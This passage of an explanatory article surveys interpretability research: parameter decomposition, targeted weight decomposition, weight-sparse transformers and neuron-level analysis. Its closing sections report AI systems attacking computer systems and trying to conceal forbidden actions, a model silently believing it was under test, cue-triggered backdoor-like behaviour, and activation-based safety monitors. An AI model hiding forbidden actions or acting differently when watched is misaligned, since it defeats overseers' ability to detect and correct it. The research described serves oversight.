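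Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring the answer to stay the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary parts, fully or partially. By this standard, context 1 needs B, C1 and C2, while context 0 still needs only A. These lists nearly give the rule that a goes through by default, and c blocks a and lets b through instead.

In a trained network, nobody knows the parts beforehand, so the method has to learn them. The parts must add up to the original weights, with any remainder kept small. A second network estimates for each token how important each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards estimates that declare few parts important, and penalises parts that are important too often, which encourages it to separate unrelated jobs. (This could split A further, into one part for positive and one for negative values of a.)

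There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, so training tries some at random and searches for others that increase the error most. The search starts with one combination, calculates how small changes to it would affect the error, and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the error. It must keep the important parts but can remove any fraction of each unimportant one.

### What the method found in a small language model

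Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 possible parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, each token needed 205 of the parts in use, or 2.1%. Many of the parts in attention layers spanned several heads, so a researcher who studies one head at a time would see only a piece of each.

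With only the parts that the decomposition marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. That is a substantial loss, though the decomposition covers the whole model at once. When each method had its standard training, the decomposition did better than transcoders with the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when all the methods trained on the same objective, but the transcoders then did well only on that objective.

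The decomposition also withstands a short search for harmful removals but not a long one. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removal, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values (0 means no change), was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones.

Perfect resistance may be an unreasonable standard, because a large model contains many slight overlaps between features. These mostly cancel in normal use, but a thorough search could remove exactly the parts that make them cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Nobody has established how many steps of such a search a faithful explanation should withstand.

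### "The princess lost her crown"

One example is a small contextual rule in which the right pronoun depends on a noun earlier in the sentence. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost" and "his" a probability of 0.512 after "The prince lost".

The researchers first looked for the fewest parts that would produce "her" by themselves, and found six, which form two paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next token through an attention layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895 and also worked when "lady" replaced "princess", which would be a success by the usual standards of circuit research.

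They then searched for a second set that also had to withstand the worst removals, and found one with 150 parts. The table shows the probability of "her" for both sets.

| What happens to all other parts | Six parts | 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed to random degrees | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most harmful way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With the six parts kept, someone can choose which other parts to leave in so that the probability of "her" falls almost to zero, which random removals didn't reveal. The six parts can produce the word, but they don't suppress other parts that promote different words, just as B and C2 didn't suppress a. The first row also shows that a circuit predicting "her" with a probability of 0.895 or 1.000 has left out whatever keeps that probability well below 1 in the full model.

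Even the larger set is incomplete, since its probability falls to 0.443, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 parts. The set for "prince" had 160 parts, and 95 of them were also in the set for "princess" at the same positions, but the path for gender was not among those 95. In the six-part version for "prince", the corresponding path also responded in female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with those six parts, the model predicted "his". Removing one part of the female path from the full model also changed its top prediction to "his".

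So the model may treat "his" as the default and "her" as an exception, rather than follow a rule like "her for women, his for men". Both rules give the same answer for princes and princesses, but they differ when the text doesn't specify a gender or the signal for it gets lost, so it would be useful to learn from the weights which rule the model uses. However, the evidence comes from one pair of sentences and from small circuits that fail the strict test.

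In a second example, the model has to close a bracket of the right kind. After "< u , v", it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, which requires information about which bracket is open. Removing two parts of the model together lowers this probability to 0.046, and other closing symbols, such as ")", become more likely. These two parts evidently help to select the kind of bracket, while other parts carry the information that something needs closing.

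The bracket example also shows that ablation can easily mislead. Removing the output parts of one attention layer at the last token reduced the full model's probability of ">" to 0.015. In the extracted circuit of 158 parts, removing the same parts had no effect when everything outside the circuit was also removed. Under the most harmful removal, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

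### Decomposing only what matters

Decomposing every weight takes a lot of computation, and many questions concern only one kind of input. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what the weights contribute on a chosen set of inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. They also train the decomposition on ordinary text, where the remainder is always available. Without that text, the method found parts that explained the chosen inputs, but removing them caused widespread errors on other inputs.

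Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts still predicted CSS fairly well, but on English it tended to predict "the". One part was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it seems to depend on the kind of text as well as on the spaces, although they have not worked out how.

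Vigouroux and Sharkey's most convincing test used a larger, 12-layer model. In Python code, programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both. They chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped what the two parts in each pair add to the activations. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, even where it wrote "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

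Training had not optimised the parts for such an exchange, and the researchers tried it only on these two pairs, so the result is much better evidence than a plausible description. The task was easy, though, because it involved short phrases the model had memorised word for word. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a model has several mechanisms for the same behaviour, their method may find one and leave the others in the remainder.

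Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their method learns activation features and weight parts together, and each part is active only when its matching feature is. Training compares the parts' combined output with that of the original matrix rather than checking the model's final answer, so the training signal doesn't have to be sent back through all later layers.

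To test whether the parts had a clear meaning, they showed a language model judge four text examples on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the judge was right 62% of the time for their method and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for an older method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The older method's parts also overlapped far more in the tokens they responded to.

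In the main comparison, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one weight matrix in each model, and Qwen-3-8B has about 250. They also dropped the requirement that the output be preserved when unimportant parts are removed, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The new parts are easier to describe, but there is less reason to believe that the description includes everything important. So far, that requirement has been practical only in models that are tiny by current standards.

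### Models with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which about 99% of the weights had to be zero, which left far fewer connections to trace. The remaining weights formed small, readable circuits for particular tasks. But researchers can't use this method to explain a model already trained in the normal way.

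In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable purpose. For each weight, they identified the tokens on which setting it to zero changes the model's predictions. From those tokens, a language model wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description was a predicate, a short program that returns true or false for any position in a text. For example, one predicate returned true if the previous token was a quotation mark and the current token consisted of letters.

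Every predicate then had to pass a test that restored a removed weight only where the predicate was true, and then only where it was false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.010. With the weight restored only where the predicate is true, the error is still 0.002 too high, so those positions account for 80% of the effect. With the weight restored only where the predicate is false, the error is 0.009 too high, so those positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A predicate needed a score of at least 75% to pass, and it couldn't be true at more than half of all positions.

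The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that had a passing predicate. The weights came from the blocks between attention layers. In the last column, a predicate passed only if its average score on ten new stretches of text was reliably high.

| Model | On the text used to write the predicate | On one new text | Reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
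| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same design, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed reliably. The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% in Pythia-70M shows how many descriptions would have looked right without a check on new text.

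A predicate of this kind describes the context in which a weight matters. In the four-unit network, for example, a predicate could specify that the weight on b in h3 matters when c = 1 and b is positive. It would not describe what the weight does in those cases or how it works with other weights. In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, perhaps because they matter in several unrelated situations or because their effects are too small to measure.

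### The retreat from complete explanations

Fully explaining neural networks used to be the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

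This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey also writes that partial answers are now needed more urgently. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were computing at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

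Tools that translate activations into ordinary language have made faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and other methods supported this finding. However, the training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not true or readable descriptions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

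A monitor of this kind is limited for contextual rules because it describes only what a model represents on the current input. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions fishing, its activations on other prompts may contain nothing unusual. The monitor might catch the problem when the cue appears, but only an explanation of the weights could reveal it beforehand. This is the best argument for continuing to study weights, even if nobody manages to explain all of them.

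Some researchers also think the task is easier than it looked. Nick Cammarata, who worked on several early studies of individual units, argues that researchers misread the evidence for tangled units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. In an image network retrained with an improved design, almost every unit in the last layer was easy to interpret, although the last-layer units in the old version had seemed hopeless.

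Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. These percentages don't contradict the 0.4% for single weights in Pythia-70M, since a unit combines hundreds or thousands of weights and can have a clear job even if no single weight does. Even if we knew each unit's job, we would still have to explain how the units interact. In AlgZoo's network of 432 weights, for example, explaining the units that track the maximum did not reveal the rule for the whole network.

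In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual units are useful without further training. The weights give each unit a fixed list of numbers, which it adds to the residual stream after multiplying them by an activation that depends on the context. Selected units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing the units of a fine-tuned model with those of its original version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

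Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and those that generalised appeared to work somewhat like a backdoor, in which a cue changes the model's behaviour. A test of the answers alone could easily miss the difference, since the model will fail the question whether the fact has been removed or only hidden.

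These methods still depend on the text researchers use to find what activates a unit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short forum post responding to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the dataset is central to how hard interpretation is. A unit that seems to have one function on ordinary text may have another on a kind of prompt nobody has tried. Researchers can inspect the unit's weights, but they can't yet read that second function from them without first finding a prompt that brings it out.
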